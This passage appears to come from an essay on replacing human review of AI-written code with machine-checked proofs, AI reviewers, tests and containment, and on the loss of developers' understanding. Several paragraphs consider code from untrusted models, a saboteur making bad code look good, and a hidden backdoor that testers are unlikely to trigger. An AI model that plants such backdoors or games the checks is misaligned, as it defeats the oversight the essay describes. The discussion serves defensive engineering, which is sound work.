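A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test runs it on only a few. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it or trust its author.

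Suppose an AI proves that a program for opening image files can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof is far stronger than passing a million tests, but it doesn't show that the program displays the right picture.

Memory errors are wrong in every program, so one specification of this kind can serve many of them. The refund function needs a specification of its own, and a careless one would prove nothing useful. Take this attempt:

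> If `refund` pays customer *c* for order *o*, then `may_refund` returned true.

The faulty function meets this specification. It always calls `may_refund` and stops if the check fails, so an AI could write a correct proof and the checker would accept it. The specification repeats the agent's mistake, because it treats the check as if it established who owns the order. A better version is:

> If `refund` pays customer *c* for order *o*, then the stored record of *o* names *c* as its owner.

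No valid proof of this exists for the faulty function, because a customer who enters someone else's order number gets paid, and the stored record names the other person. An agent trying to write the proof would fail, which would reveal the flaw.

A person who knows the shop's policy therefore has to read the specification, including its assumptions, because an agent could make the proof easy by assuming that customers only enter their own order numbers. This takes much less time than reading the code, but the reader has to notice what is missing. For example, the better version of the specification still lets the function pay the wrong amount, pay twice or pay after the deadline.

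Proofs are useful for code from untrusted models because the checker applies the same standard to every author, so a saboteur gains nothing from making bad code look good. But a proof covers only the code and the property that someone chose to check. A proof about the public source of XZ Utils wouldn't have covered the malicious script, which was only in the release package.

### What each replacement covers

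These companies have replaced human reading with a mix of measures, few of which are containment. Machine-checked proofs in the table count as testing because they check the program's behaviour against a stated requirement.

| Replacement | Type | What it takes over from human reviewers | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules and risk scores | Automated review | Deciding which changes need attention | Judging whether the code is right |
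| AI reviewers | Automated review | Finding many defects | Defects that the author and reviewer models both miss |
| Automated and acceptance tests | Testing | Checking the cases someone thought of | All other cases |
| Machine-checked proofs | Testing | Checking a stated property for every input covered | Deciding whether it is the right property |
| Feature switches, gradual release and rollback | Containment | Nothing, but they limit the harm from missed flaws | Wrong results that nobody notices |
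| A sandbox around the coding agent | Containment | Nothing | Every flaw in the finished code |

Meta and the Claude Code team can do without much human reading of their code because they check it in other ways. A company that copied only their sandboxes and speed would lack those checks.

### The case for reading less

Some developers have stopped reading code entirely. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) starts every project from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". He accepts that the rule isn't safe in itself, but uses it to force himself to build other protections.

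Martin writes the requirements himself. Agents write the code and the tests, automatic rules block common faults, and several different models review the result. One model receives only the changes, another the whole project, and another only the specification. He then uses the software as a customer would and tries to break it.

This could work well for the refund function. The call to `may_refund` may reassure a reviewer, but a tester who enters a stranger's order number will see the credit arrive. But Martin would have to think of trying that, which takes the same insight a reviewer needs. His method is much weaker against a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the secret condition has almost no chance of triggering it.

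Martin expects some additional downtime and early bugs, and accepts them in exchange for the extra speed. That is a reasonable choice for someone working on his own projects, but a bank's customers might not agree to it. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, also tells developers to stop reading code, but makes an exception for critical infrastructure and anything that could endanger lives.

Osmani takes a more moderate position. He used to advise developers to read every generated line, and now thinks how carefully they read should depend on the change. He still thinks every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it. He says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

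In Osmani's view, how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. By this standard, the shop could stop reading changes to its page layout, which are easy to check and reverse. It should keep reading refund code, because it can't recover credit that customers have spent.

A named owner provides accountability, which none of the measures in the table can, whether containment, automated review or testing. But a person can own a decision without understanding it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Osmani doubts that anybody can read that much more code carefully. If owners rarely have time to look at the changes, naming them tells the company whom to ask after a failure but doesn't prevent the failure.

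### Lost understanding

Martin and Osmani both accept that review did more than find bugs. When Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% concerned defects. Martin lists learning the codebase and keeping up with colleagues' work among the real losses, and says teams now have to recover them deliberately.

Other developers put more weight on the understanding people gain by reading or writing code. In an essay for Every, one developer could tell from even brief reading when a codebase was becoming too complicated, and feared losing that sense after giving up manual review. threedots.tech argues that people who write code by hand discover unusual cases as they work, while those who get it from an agent have to reconstruct the context before they can take responsibility for the code.

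Agarwal and colleagues have tried to turn such worries into a causal theory. They used language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then worked out by hand how the writers thought one thing affected another. The theory has 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 relationships between them.

The part about understanding describes a loop. As agents produce more code, reviewers examine each change less closely and learn less about the codebase. The team comes to own more code it doesn't understand, which Agarwal and colleagues call comprehension debt, and this makes the next review harder and less effective. Reviewers also get less practice, so their skills stop growing.

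The theory predicts that AI reviewers make part of this worse even when they are good at finding bugs, because people who don't read a change don't learn from it, and junior developers lose the conversations in which senior colleagues explain better approaches. It also predicts that comprehension debt grows when people concentrate on intent and architecture, even if they do it carefully. If so, Martin's careful work on requirements won't preserve his understanding of the code.

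But nobody has tested the theory. It is based on documents describing what practitioners believe. Some of those practitioners sell review tools, and some of the documents may be AI-generated. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory's claims as hypotheses for others to test. They also leave open whether AI review improves or harms code quality, because their sources disagree.

The loss may not always be serious. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, but this was presumably true of most large codebases long before agents. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes one substitute for that knowledge, in which engineers ask Claude about the code before they look for its author. This works for questions that somebody thinks to ask, but it is less help with problems that a reviewer would have noticed only by knowing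 how the system normally behaves.

Meta's experience fits a middle position. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's trade-off between speed and shared knowledge is currently favourable, because the diffs it handles differ from those that people usually review. Developers probably learn little from reading yet another removal of dead code. They warn that this balance may shift as RADAR takes on more kinds of change.

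Companies could measure the loss directly. They could ask a team's developers to fix faults without an AI's help, some in code the team has read and some in similar code it hasn't, and compare how long the fixes take.
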